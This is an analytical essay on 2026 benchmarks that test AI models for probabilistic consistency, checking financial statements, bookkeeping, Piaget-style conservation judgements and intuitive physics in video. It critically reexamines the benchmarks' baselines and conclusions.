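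A model's probabilities also depend on how researchers obtain them. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 100%. When the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, the sum was off by 29 points on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned towards "no" on both questions. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities, the sum was off by 12 points. For Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, it was off by 6 points. Jev's probabilities for three labels, of which exactly one applied, added up to 114% on average.

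Models may do well on a rule because they have learned a famous example of it. In a well-known psychology experiment, many people judged that a woman was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than a bank teller. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev a problem of this type, in which one option adds membership of an activist group to an occupation. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original version and wrongly in all 500 to an edited one. A model that applied the conjunction rule would have answered both correctly. In *OptimismBench*'s (2026) test, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the conjunction rule, but in 29.2% of cases its probabilities moved the wrong way as a quantity in the question changed.

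The strongest models now come close to consistency even on a harder rule, the law of total probability, which splits a forecast into cases. Potash (2026) tested seven models on it in *Latent Coherence*. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a factory will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call and compared the model's direct forecast with the one implied by its other answers. On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5's gap was more than four times GPT-6.1 Sol's on the logarithmic scale that Potash used.

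Potash's results also give better evidence that inconsistency is a sign of error, because they compare answers from the same model. In all seven models, the direct forecasts were further from the truth where the gap was larger, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A user could still use the gap to find unreliable forecasts without knowing any outcomes. But the gap does not show which answer to trust. When the two answers contradicted each other, the direct forecast was usually the worse one for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the better one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

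### Consistent and ignorant

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question always passes the negation check, because its forecasts for A and not-A add up to 100%. But it knows nothing about A, since it would give the same answer whether or not A was going to happen. It therefore does not track the truth in Nozick's sense.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues used. It fails the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, and it fails the version of that rule for three events. It also fails the rule that P(A or B) equals P(A) plus the probability of B without A, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1. On the news questions, these three rules had the highest correlations between the arbitrage metric and accuracy, from 0.63 to 0.75. On the questions from forecasting sites, the first two again had the highest correlations,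 but the third had a correlation of only 0.20. Rules that a forecaster cannot pass by always answering 50% seem to be better tests of knowledge, though ten rules and a dozen or so forecasters are too few to establish this.

Adding more consistency rules does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts obey every law of probability, so no trader can make a Dutch book against the forecaster, but they will almost certainly be wrong.

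This matters most if developers start to train models for consistency, because a model could raise its score by learning answers that are easy to keep consistent. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second model to search for new checks that the first is likely to fail. The search would soon find checks that the forecaster who always says 50% fails, but it would find none that the one who is certain about the stocks fails.

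## Balance sheets that do not balance

Bookkeepers use a consistency check called double entry. They record each transaction in at least two accounts, so that a company's assets (what it owns and is owed) always equal its liabilities (what it owes) plus its equity (the owners' share). The table covers a small repair shop's first month, leaving out tax and wear on the machine.

| Transaction | Assets | Liabilities | Equity |
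|---|---|---|---|
| The owner puts in $10,000 of cash | +$10,000 | | +$10,000 |
| The shop borrows $5,000 from a bank | +$5,000 | +$5,000 | |
| The shop buys a machine for $4,000 in cash | +$4,000 and −$4,000 | | |
| A customer pays $3,000 for a repair | +$3,000 | | +$3,000 |
| *Total* | *$18,000* | *$5,000* | *$13,000* |

These four lines determine all three financial statements, so the statements must also agree with each other. The income statement shows net income of $3,000. The cash flow statement starts from that $3,000, subtracts the $4,000 for the machine, adds the $15,000 from the owner and the bank, and ends at $14,000. The balance sheet must show the same $14,000 in cash. Its retained earnings, the part of equity that comes from past profits, must have risen by net income minus any dividends, which here is $3,000.

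These links catch errors that the balance-sheet equation misses. If someone changes net income to $3,300 on the income statement alone, the balance sheet still balances, but the figure no longer matches the cash flow statement or the rise in retained earnings.

Accounts can be wrong without breaking any rule. Suppose the bookkeeper forgets to record the repair. Assets are then $15,000, liabilities $5,000 and equity $10,000. Net income is zero, and closing cash is $11,000 on both statements that show it. These figures are all consistent, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the accounts to find the mistake, such as a bank statement that shows $14,000 in cash. An amount mistyped in the same way on both sides, or a payment entered in the wrong account, can be just as hard to detect.

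### Altered company filings

In FinVerBench, Panda tests whether models notice when these rules fail. The test uses the annual reports of 43 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each faulty set has one figure altered by one of six percentages. Some changes break a sum within a statement, some break a link between two statements, and others make this year's accounts disagree with last year's. The models received 108 sets, but Panda then dropped three whose altered figure did not appear in the text the models saw, which left the 43 clean and 62 faulty sets mentioned earlier.

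The table gives results for the 14 complete runs, from March and May 2026, and for a simple program that checks 15 accounting relations.

| Model | Rejection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| *Program with 15 rules* | *52%* | *0%* | *76%* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 57% |
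| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% | 52% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The program beat 13 of the 14 models on balanced accuracy, mainly because most models flagged nearly every clean statement. It raised no false alarms, but that was guaranteed because Panda chose rules that hold exactly in the clean data. It caught all 24 broken links between statements but only 8 of the other 38 errors, because most of those broke no rule on its list. A program like this catches a 0.5% error as easily as a 20% error if it has the right rule, and misses both if it doesn't.

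### Why models flagged clean statements

GPT-4.1's explanations show how the false alarms arose. Cisco's balance sheet gives $35.0 billion in total current assets, which are cash and anything the company expects to turn into cash or use up within a year. GPT-4.1 added the three items listed (cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory), got $18.2 billion and reported an error. The addition was correct, but the simplified statements left out $16.8 billion in other current assets, such as prepaid expenses.

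In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 found a real difference between the visible figures and mistook it for an error. For Amazon, it subtracted tax from pre-tax income, got $60.9 billion and flagged the reported net income of $77.7 billion as wrong. Panda attributes the difference to other items, such as income from companies that Amazon partly owns. GPT-4.1 accepted only two clean sets, those of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to add up approximately.

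A total always equals the sum of its parts, but a reader can use this rule only when all the parts are visible. The models applied it to statements with parts missing. Their arithmetic was right, so a calculator would not have helped.

The prompt encouraged this mistake. Panda gave the models a checklist that asked them to check whether cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory add up to total current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets, which is false for any company with goodwill or long-term investments. A program did no better with rules like these. When Panda expanded its list from 15 relations to 30, including some with missing parts, it caught every error but also flagged every set without errors. A model that followed the checklist exactly would do much the same.

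The prompt also told the models to flag only genuine errors, so a careful reader had grounds to accept Cisco's accounts. The results therefore don't show whether the models lacked judgement or were following a bad checklist. Panda warns against treating the scores as a general ranking of how well models verify accounts. A second version of the prompt tells models not to assume that the visible lines add up to the whole total, but Panda left comparing the two prompts for later work. The only evidence from other prompts is that MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean set of accounts even without the checklist.

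### Stray decimals

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, made no mistakes, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything. Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but with only 43 clean sets, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

Part of Sonnet 4's success came from spotting stray decimals, which requires no accounting. Companies usually report figures in whole millions or thousands of dollars, but changing a figure by a percentage can leave a fraction. When Panda raised $532 million by 0.5%, the result was $534.66 million, and Sonnet 4 pointed to the ".66" as suspicious.

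Rounding the altered figures removed this cue, which probably explains most of the drop in Sonnet 4's rejection rate to 79% (49 of the 62 errors). Rounding probably made few errors too small to notice. The $534.66 million figure, for example, rounds to $535 million, which is still $3 million too high, and most figures in these companies' accounts are much larger. Qwen 3 235B's rejection rate fell from 94% to 84% after rounding, and Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. Panda did not repeat the rounded test for all the models.

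Even with rounded figures, Sonnet 4 caught 17 more errors than the 15-rule program. In some replies it checked the accounts as an auditor would, for example by comparing net income on two statements and reporting that the figures differed. But the companies are famous and their filings are public, so it may also have remembered some of the true figures. Panda could not rule this out without testing invented companies or filings published after the models' training.

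### Entries and totals that disagree

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses invented companies, so a model cannot have memorized their accounts. Each model receives a company's opening balances and a bundle of documents, such as invoices, bank statements and contracts, rather than finished statements. Some of the documents are irrelevant. The model must write the journal entries, cite the documents that support each one, produce the closing balance sheet and report any contradiction between documents.

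A journal entry names one account to debit and another to credit. A debit raises an asset or lowers a liability, and a credit does the reverse. In one bundle, a manufacturer receives an invoice for £37,480.16 when a pound costs $1.3234, and pays it after the pound has risen to $1.3720.

| Event | Debit | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Raw materials | Accounts payable | $49,601.24 |
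| The company settles the debt | Accounts payable | Cash | $49,601.24 |
| The dearer pound adds to the cost | Foreign exchange loss | Cash | $1,821.54 |

Raw materials rise by $49,601.24, cash falls by $51,422.78, and the loss reduces equity by the difference. A model could write all three entries correctly and still report the wrong closing cash, for instance by leaving out the third entry when it adds up the totals.

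Tumpati and colleagues therefore scored two balance sheets for each reply, the one the model reported and the one their own ledger program produced from the model's entries. The table covers the 480 bundles without a planted contradiction.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet from its entries correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
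| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

For the last four models, the gap between the two scores was 26 to 41 percentage points. In many of these replies, the entries were good enough to produce the right balance sheet, but the model reported a different one. Software could have detected this contradiction without an answer key. Language models rarely contradicted themselves in a single chat when they made forecasts, but the forecasts required them to keep only a few numbers consistent, while a closing balance can depend on more than 20 entries.

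The settings may explain much of the gap. Only GPT-5 and Grok-4.3 showed little or no gap. GPT-5 was the only model that the researchers ran with reasoning on, at low effort, while the others had to write the totals without any room for working. Grok-4.3's gap was small partly because it wrote only 40% of the expected entries, so its two balance sheets were often both wrong.

The bundles came in five levels of difficulty, from about 8 documents to about 35. Gemini 3 Flash reported the right balance sheet for 95% of the easiest bundles and 2% of the hardest. Adding irrelevant documents also lowered its scores, but harder accounting lowered them more.

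A model can get the right totals without good evidence for them. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A prompt that stressed citations barely helped. Removing the irrelevant documents cut the error rate by 26 percentage points, so the model seems to have had trouble choosing between similar documents.

### Documents that contradict each other

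The other 230 bundles each contain a planted contradiction, with ten bundles for each of 23 kinds. In one, a company charges a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate has expired and another document gives California's tax rate as 8.25%. The correct response is to name the kind of contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

Across the six models, 80% of replies reported that something was wrong, and 72% also named the right kind of contradiction. The table gives the share that did both for seven of the 23 kinds.

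| Contradiction | Detected |
|---|---|
| A bank statement's closing balance conflicts with its transactions | 98% |
| The amount sent from one bank account differs from the amount received in another | 97% |
| A tax exemption certificate is invalid or conflicts with the tax charged | 82% |
| An invoice's total does not match its subtotal and tax | 60% |
| The company applies the tax rules of the wrong place | 37% |
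| Revenue does not follow the schedule for the work in a contract | 28% |
| A claim for recoverable tax lacks supporting documents | 23% |

The models did badly on some contradictions that require tax or revenue rules, as one might expect. They also did worse on invoice totals, which require only addition, than on exemption certificates. Some may have noticed the invoice problem but given it another label, such as a wrong tax total. The scores cover only bundles that contain a contradiction, so they leave out false alarms.

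A certified accountant reviewed the smaller set of 143 bundles, which includes one contradiction of each of the 23 kinds. The accountant confirmed that all 23 contradictions were real, though three fit their labels only loosely.

### What happens when software checks the totals

Tumpati and colleagues then tested whether models could correct their own totals. Their ledger program compared each model's reported balance sheet with the one its entries implied and returned the differences. For example, it might show current assets of $48,500 on the balance sheet but $51,300 from the entries, a difference of −$2,800. The program did not reveal the correct answers, and the model had one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B.

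One test used 45 bundles for which Gemini 3 Flash's entries gave the right balance sheet but the balance sheet it reported was wrong. One round of feedback fixed 84% of them, while using the ledger to choose the best of three new attempts fixed 29%.

The same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. Detection fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment had only 23 contradictions, so these are net losses of 3, 4 and 12 cases, and only Haiku's is large. Detection probably fell because a model that missed a contradiction at first then received a list of differences between totals and tried to make the totals agree, although the documents could not be reconciled. A check on one invariant can therefore distract a model from a violation of another. A second round of feedback improved Gemini 3 Flash's balance sheets slightly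 more, bringing the total gain to 36 points, but increased its loss on contradictions to 22 points.

### Errors that leave the books balanced

An unrecorded repair or a payment in the wrong account carries over into later months, because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. The company Penrose measured this with its AccountingBench test by having models keep a real software company's books for a year and comparing their balances with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant after the first month, but later their balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category, recorded others before they had understood the source data, and then struggled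 to correct these errors.

Models tested in 2026 also chose the wrong account far more often than the wrong amount. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which covers transactions in crypto-assets, 2,328 of 4,248 runs used a wrong account and 198 had a wrong amount. Most of the runs with a wrong account had as many lines as the correct entry, so the models had usually swapped one account for another. If a model debits the wrong account with the right amount, debits still equal credits, so checking the balance-sheet equation does not reveal the error.

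A reconciliation that balances can discourage a model from looking further. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to compare a fictional law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with its general ledger, and check whether the firm had classified the costs correctly. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, found that both balances were zero and took this as evidence that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of an asset, so the money was missing from both balances. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document that showed how to treat them.

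APEX-Accounting, built by the companies Mercor and Ramp, contains 160 such tasks. The best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. This score is weak evidence of how well models do ordinary accounting work. Models had scored consistently high on the original pool of 599 tasks, so Benchek and colleagues kept only the hardest groups. They also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information, so the benchmark does not test whether a model withholds an answer when it should.

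Scores on accounting tasks also go out of date quickly. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a later Mercor study in which 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified versions of APEX-Accounting tasks. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants.

Fixed rules remain hard to beat when they cover the errors in question. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a year of books and tax filings for fictional Brazilian companies and planted errors in them, such as an owner's personal spending recorded as a company expense. For most kinds of error, they then recomputed the later records so that the books stayed consistent despite the error. They scored each audit in money, charging the expected fine for each missed error and 250 reais for each false alarm.

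In a November 2026 test on 60 of these companies, adding an AI agent to a program of fixed rules produced 9 more true findings and 123 more false alarms. On average, the combination cost slightly less than the rules alone, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the combination cost more in 45 of the 54 companies where the two results differed. Using the same model only to transcribe scanned documents, and leaving the checking to the rules, cost less than the combination in 54 companies and more in none. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because a check on their scoring system failed.

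The rules had an advantage because the researchers who wrote them also planted the errors. In another test, on 30 companies, the researchers reworded some errors after finalizing the rules. The rules then missed all 15 errors in which a delivery stamp used an unfamiliar date format, while the agent found all 15. The agent found 20 of 45 errors across three other reworded kinds, which depended more on meaning.

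## Poured liquid and flattened clay: has the quantity changed?

In the accounting tests, models receive quantities as numbers, but in another group of tests, vision-language models must judge a quantity by eye. These tests are based on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who showed children two rows of coins, lined up one to one. After the children agreed that the rows had the same number of coins, he spread out one row and asked again. Children under about seven say that the longer row now has more, as Poirel, Borst and colleagues (2012) describe in *Number Conservation is Related to Children's Prefrontal Inhibitory Control*. In the other classic tasks, an adult moves one of two equal sticks, rolls out a ball of clay, or pours water into a glass of another shape. Psychologists call the understanding that the amount stays the same "conservation".

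*Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* lists three reasons an older child can give for answering "same": nobody added or removed a coin, the longer row has wider gaps, and pushing the coins back together would restore the original row. Piaget thought that younger children had not yet grasped the last of these, reversibility. Later psychologists argue that children must also learn to suppress the rule of thumb that longer means more. Vision-language models have a different bias, which is mostly toward answering "same".

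### A test in which nothing changed

In *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) gave such tasks to five models, including GPT-4o. Their benchmark, ConserveBench, which they presented at a workshop in 2025, has 365 items. Some items included images from before, during and after the change, and the prompt explained that they showed one continuous process. The others included a single image, such as two rows of coins of different lengths.

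GPT-4o got 97.4% of the three-image items right but only 31.2% of the single-image ones. When it misjudged which row had more coins, it always chose the more tightly packed one, which is the opposite of the mistake young children make. The researchers concluded that models know the law of conservation without understanding "more" and "less". But GPT-4o's score on the three-image items is not evidence that it knew the law, because the quantity never changed in those items and a model that always answered "same" would have scored 100%.

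### Pairs with a real change

ConservationBench, which Luo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, fixes this flaw. It has 192 videos in which the quantity stays the same (48 for each of four properties) and 192 matched controls in which the quantity changes.

| Property | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One of two equal rows of coins becomes more spread out | The same, but the row also gains a coin |
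| Length | One of two equal straws moves | The straw moves and its length changes |
| Volume | All the liquid goes into a glass of another shape | Much of the liquid stays in the first glass |
| Size | A lump of playdough takes a new shape | Much of the dough stays in the experimenter's hand |

Each question offers three answers in shuffled order, such as "Yes, they are the same", "No, the upper row has more coins" and "No, the lower row has more coins". The models received between 3 and 16 still frames from each video. Using three ways of choosing the frames and four prompts brought the total to 23,040 questions. Six people answered a sample of 864 questions and got 98% right.

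Neither half of the benchmark is a fair test on its own. A young child who thinks a longer row has more coins would fail the videos in which the number of coins stays the same but pass those in which a coin is added, because the added coin always goes into the row that gets longer. The volume and size controls always end with less material, so a model that always answered "less" would pass all of them.

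### Scores on the two halves

The table shows some of the 112 models that Luo and colleagues tested, along with three imaginary ones that never look at the video.

| | Unchanged | Changed | Average | Both right in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 83.0% | 46.4% | 64.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 60.4% | 37.2% |
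| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 63.7% | 33.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 49.4% | 1.6% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus | 0.7% | 51.5% | 26.1% | 0.3% |
| *Always answers "same"* | *100%* | *0%* | *50%* | *0%* |
| *Guesses among three answers* | *33.3%* | *33.3%* | *33.3%* | *11.1%* |
| *Guesses between "same" and the right direction of change* | *50%* | *50%* | *50%* | *25%* |

Across all 112 models, scores on the unchanged and changed videos had a correlation of −0.51, so models that did better on one set tended to do worse on the other. We would expect this if models differ mainly in how readily they answer "same". InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, a very small model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the unchanged videos but got almost none of the changed ones right.

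Luo and colleagues say that most models averaged only slightly above the chance level of 33.3%. A model that always answered "same" would average 50%, and only 19 of the 112 models did better, five of them by less than a point. No model that ignores the video can average more than 50%, because if it answers "same" 70% of the time, for example, it can get at most 30% of the changed videos right. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a change in at least 44% of the videos that had one and at most 6% of those that didn't, so its answers did depend on what happened in the video.

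### The guessing rate for pairs

Luo and colleagues compare the pair scores with a threshold of 33.3%, but random guessing would score only one in nine, or 11.1%, on pairs. Twenty-seven models score above 11.1%. GPT-5 scores 33.1%, just below the paper's threshold but about three times the guessing rate.

A fairer baseline might be a guesser who knows which way the quantity would change, since the controls often make this predictable. That guesser gets 25% of pairs right, and eight models do better. The strongest models of 2025 perform well above guessing but far below people. The criticism of the weaker models still holds, because most of the 112 scored lower than random answers would have.

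### Blank frames and bare questions

To find out where the habit comes from, Luo and colleagues tested 62 of the models with every video frame replaced by a plain white image. In a second control, they gave only the text. With blank frames, the models repeated 85.7% of their original "same" answers, and they switched to "same" in 71.5% of cases where they had answered "more" and 75.4% of cases where they had answered "less". With text alone, all three figures were around 70%. The models thus lean towards "same" on the basis of the text.

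Luo and colleagues also treat the 85.7% as the models' accuracy on unchanged items without pictures. They compare it with about 60% on the real videos and conclude that the pictures interfere with the models' judgement. This misreads the number. According to the caption of their figure, the cases are sorted by the model's earlier answer, not by the correct one, and the caption must be right. With blank frames, an unchanged item and its control are the same question, so if the cases were sorted by the correct answer, the percentage for unchanged items would fall between the other two, but 85.7% is well above both.

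The comparison still holds in a weaker form. Overall, the models answered "same" to at least 71.5% of the blank items. That answer is always right on the unchanged half, so they would still score higher there without pictures than with them. A textual prior toward "same" would produce that higher score, and it would also produce wrong answers on the changed half nearly three times out of four.

Other visual tests have the same weakness. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models that received no images answered 0 to every question in one task and 3 to every question in another, and still scored 51% and 43%. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models often describe an image they never received and reason from it.

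It is less clear that the prior is a belief about conservation. "Same" was the only answer that began with "Yes", so the models may have preferred to agree. Asking "Has the amount changed?" would separate the two explanations. A further experiment suggests that the prior depends on the wording. When 12 models received a written description of each video, they still mostly answered "same" about number and length. For volume and size the pattern reversed, and they got only 1% and 4% of the unchanged items right but 80% and 68% of the changed ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that a description of pouring or flattening leads a model to assume that the amount changed. The descriptions may also have left out how much material stayed behind. Human reviewers checked them, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which wrote them, got only 22% of the changed videos right itself.

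### When the picture wins

Models can follow the evidence even when it contradicts their priors. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They kept only the cases in which a model gave the expected answer without the picture. When shown the picture, the models gave the answer it supported in 64% to 82% of cases. Blurring the picture made this less likely, as did a stronger prior, and the two effects were independent and additive.

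The models' answers depended mainly on the odd object itself. In most of the models, turning the eagle grey shifted the answer more than turning everything else in the picture grey. When shown only a crop of the odd object, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave the answer that matched the picture in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of equal size.

If models weigh evidence in the same way in ConservationBench, they should do badly on its controls, where the evidence is often inconspicuous, such as one extra coin or some liquid in the bottom of a glass. But people see these details easily, and Vankadaru and DuTell tested still pictures, not changes over time.

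### Frames, prompts and model size

Luo and colleagues tried several ways of helping the models, and almost none worked. Giving the models more frames made no reliable difference. This is unsurprising for number and length, since a viewer can count the coins or compare the straws in the last frame alone. But it was also true for volume and size, where the viewer must see whether any material stayed behind. For volume and size, evenly spaced frames worked better than frames chosen by people or by another model.

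The prompt affected results only on the tests of number and length. Telling the model that the images showed a continuous process helped slightly, while asking it to describe what happened before answering made its answers worse. In the 15 best models, neither the prompt nor the number of frames had a significant effect.

Adding a definition of conservation to the prompt did not help 12 models either. They answered correctly on 68% to 86% of the videos in which the quantity stayed the same, depending on the property, and on 1% to 13% of the controls, in which it changed. This is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because the definition said that quantities stay the same when their appearance changes. A model that applied it literally would get every control wrong.

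Larger models did somewhat better on the changed videos. Model size explained 24% of the variation in scores there, but only 2% on the unchanged videos. A modest improvement in noticing real changes fits the data better than Luo and colleagues' interpretation, a growing bias towards reporting a change, because such a bias would also have lowered scores on the unchanged videos. Cosmos Reason, a model trained further on physical common sense, still got under 5% of the number and length controls right.

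### Confident mistakes

Luo and colleagues then looked inside one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as it answered questions about changed videos. They measured its confidence by how much more probable it rated its top answer than its second. The model was more confident when it wrongly answered "same" than when it correctly reported a change, so it was not answering "same" because it was unsure.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. When the model wrongly answered "same", its later layers gave more weight to the first frame and less to later frames than when it answered correctly. The researchers think the model focuses on the starting state and fails to update it. But the pattern could also be a by-product of an answer the model had already reached, and they did not test whether changing the attention weights would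 change the answers. They call the analysis preliminary.

In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in a different way. The video showed some of the liquid staying behind, and the model noted that both glasses held liquid at the end and inferred that the original amount had been divided between them. The second glass therefore held less than the first had at the start, but Claude compared the two levels, judged them about equal and answered "same".

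### Does "cannot" hold?

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, the title of Luo and colleagues' paper, is close to the truth for most of the 112 models, many of them small, at least in this format. It is too strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose pair score was almost four times the guessing rate, though that model reasons about these changes unreliably and misses more than half of the real changes. The researchers also predict that further training is unlikely to solve the problem, but they tested this only with Cosmos Reason.

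The title's claim also applies only to models from 2025 and earlier. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published ConservationBench results for a model released in 2026. Scores on ConservationBench correlate with scores on nine other visual benchmarks, so models that have improved on those may have improved on ConservationBench too.

The nearest recent evidence is *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models in October on 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People got 93.1% right, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the images and videos, so guessing from the text alone explains little of its result. Scores rose quickly between versions, from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 44.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. None of the questions pairs an unchanged quantity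 with a changed one, so the scores don't show whether the newest models still answer "same" by habit. But they make it unlikely that the gap between models and people has closed.

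## Videos of impossible events

In the conservation tests, most vision-language models tended to answer "same" because of the wording alone. Tests that measure a model's prediction error on videos of impossible events avoid this problem because they ask no question. Psychologists developed this method, called violation of expectation, to study infants, who cannot answer questions.

In a typical infant study, infants watch two nearly identical scenes. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side, while in the other it never comes out. If infants look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing. Infants may also look longer at a scene because they like the look of it, so experimenters usually begin with trials that get them used to the display.

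### Prediction error as surprise

Much of the work on AI models concerns V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta. Meta trained them on ordinary videos with parts masked out. An encoder turns each patch of video into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor uses the representations of the visible patches to predict those of the masked ones. The model never has to reproduce pixels, so it can in principle ignore unpredictable details, such as the flutter of leaves. Its training includes no labels for possible and impossible events.

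To measure surprise, researchers give the model the first frames of a clip and let it predict the representations of the frames that follow. They then encode the real frames and compute

S = d(predicted representation, observed representation)

where d is a distance, usually the average absolute difference. If the model predicted the numbers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and the real frames gave 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the differences would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0, and S would be about 0.17. Real representations contain far more numbers. For a long clip, researchers slide a window of 16 to 32 frames along the video and take the average or the largest error.

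A clip of a busy street gives a higher S than a clip of an empty room even when nothing impossible happens, so researchers compare two matched clips and count the model as correct if S is higher for the impossible one. This is the more lenient kind of pairwise accuracy, and random guessing scores 50%.

IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes, and its successor IntPhys 2 group their clips in fours to keep models from relying on shortcuts. In one set from IntPhys 2, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in it.

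| | Ball carries straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

Suppose a model has not learned what bricks do and predicts changes of course poorly. It picks the right clip when there is no brick and the wrong clip when there is one, so it scores 50%.

### A score of 98%

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues reported the best-known result in February 2025, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models don't output a prediction error, so the researchers showed them both clips and asked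 which was impossible.

Some psychologists hold that humans have innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects, space and number, known as core knowledge. V-JEPA has no such systems built in. Garrido and colleagues argue that if it learned from video alone that objects persist, then a learner does not need core knowledge to acquire such rules. They found that even a model trained on about a week of video scored above chance.

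A smaller V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks on object permanence in all three benchmarks, but not on solidity, collisions or constancy of colour. Garrido and colleagues suspect it processed too few frames per second to follow precise contacts. On a private set of IntPhys clips, the larger V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online, and both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

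There were already reasons for caution. For each rule and model, the researchers reported the highest score across context lengths, so the figures show each model at its best. Untrained networks also picked the right clip 58% of the time on GRASP's items about support, so those clips contain cues that a network can use without training. On IntPhys the untrained networks scored only 51% or 52%, so this control did not reveal the problems found later.

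### IntPhys 2

With IntPhys apparently close to solved, several of the same researchers built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 photorealistic clips, made with a video-game engine, test permanence, immutability, continuity and solidity. In every clip, something is out of view for part of the time, sometimes because the camera turns away and back.

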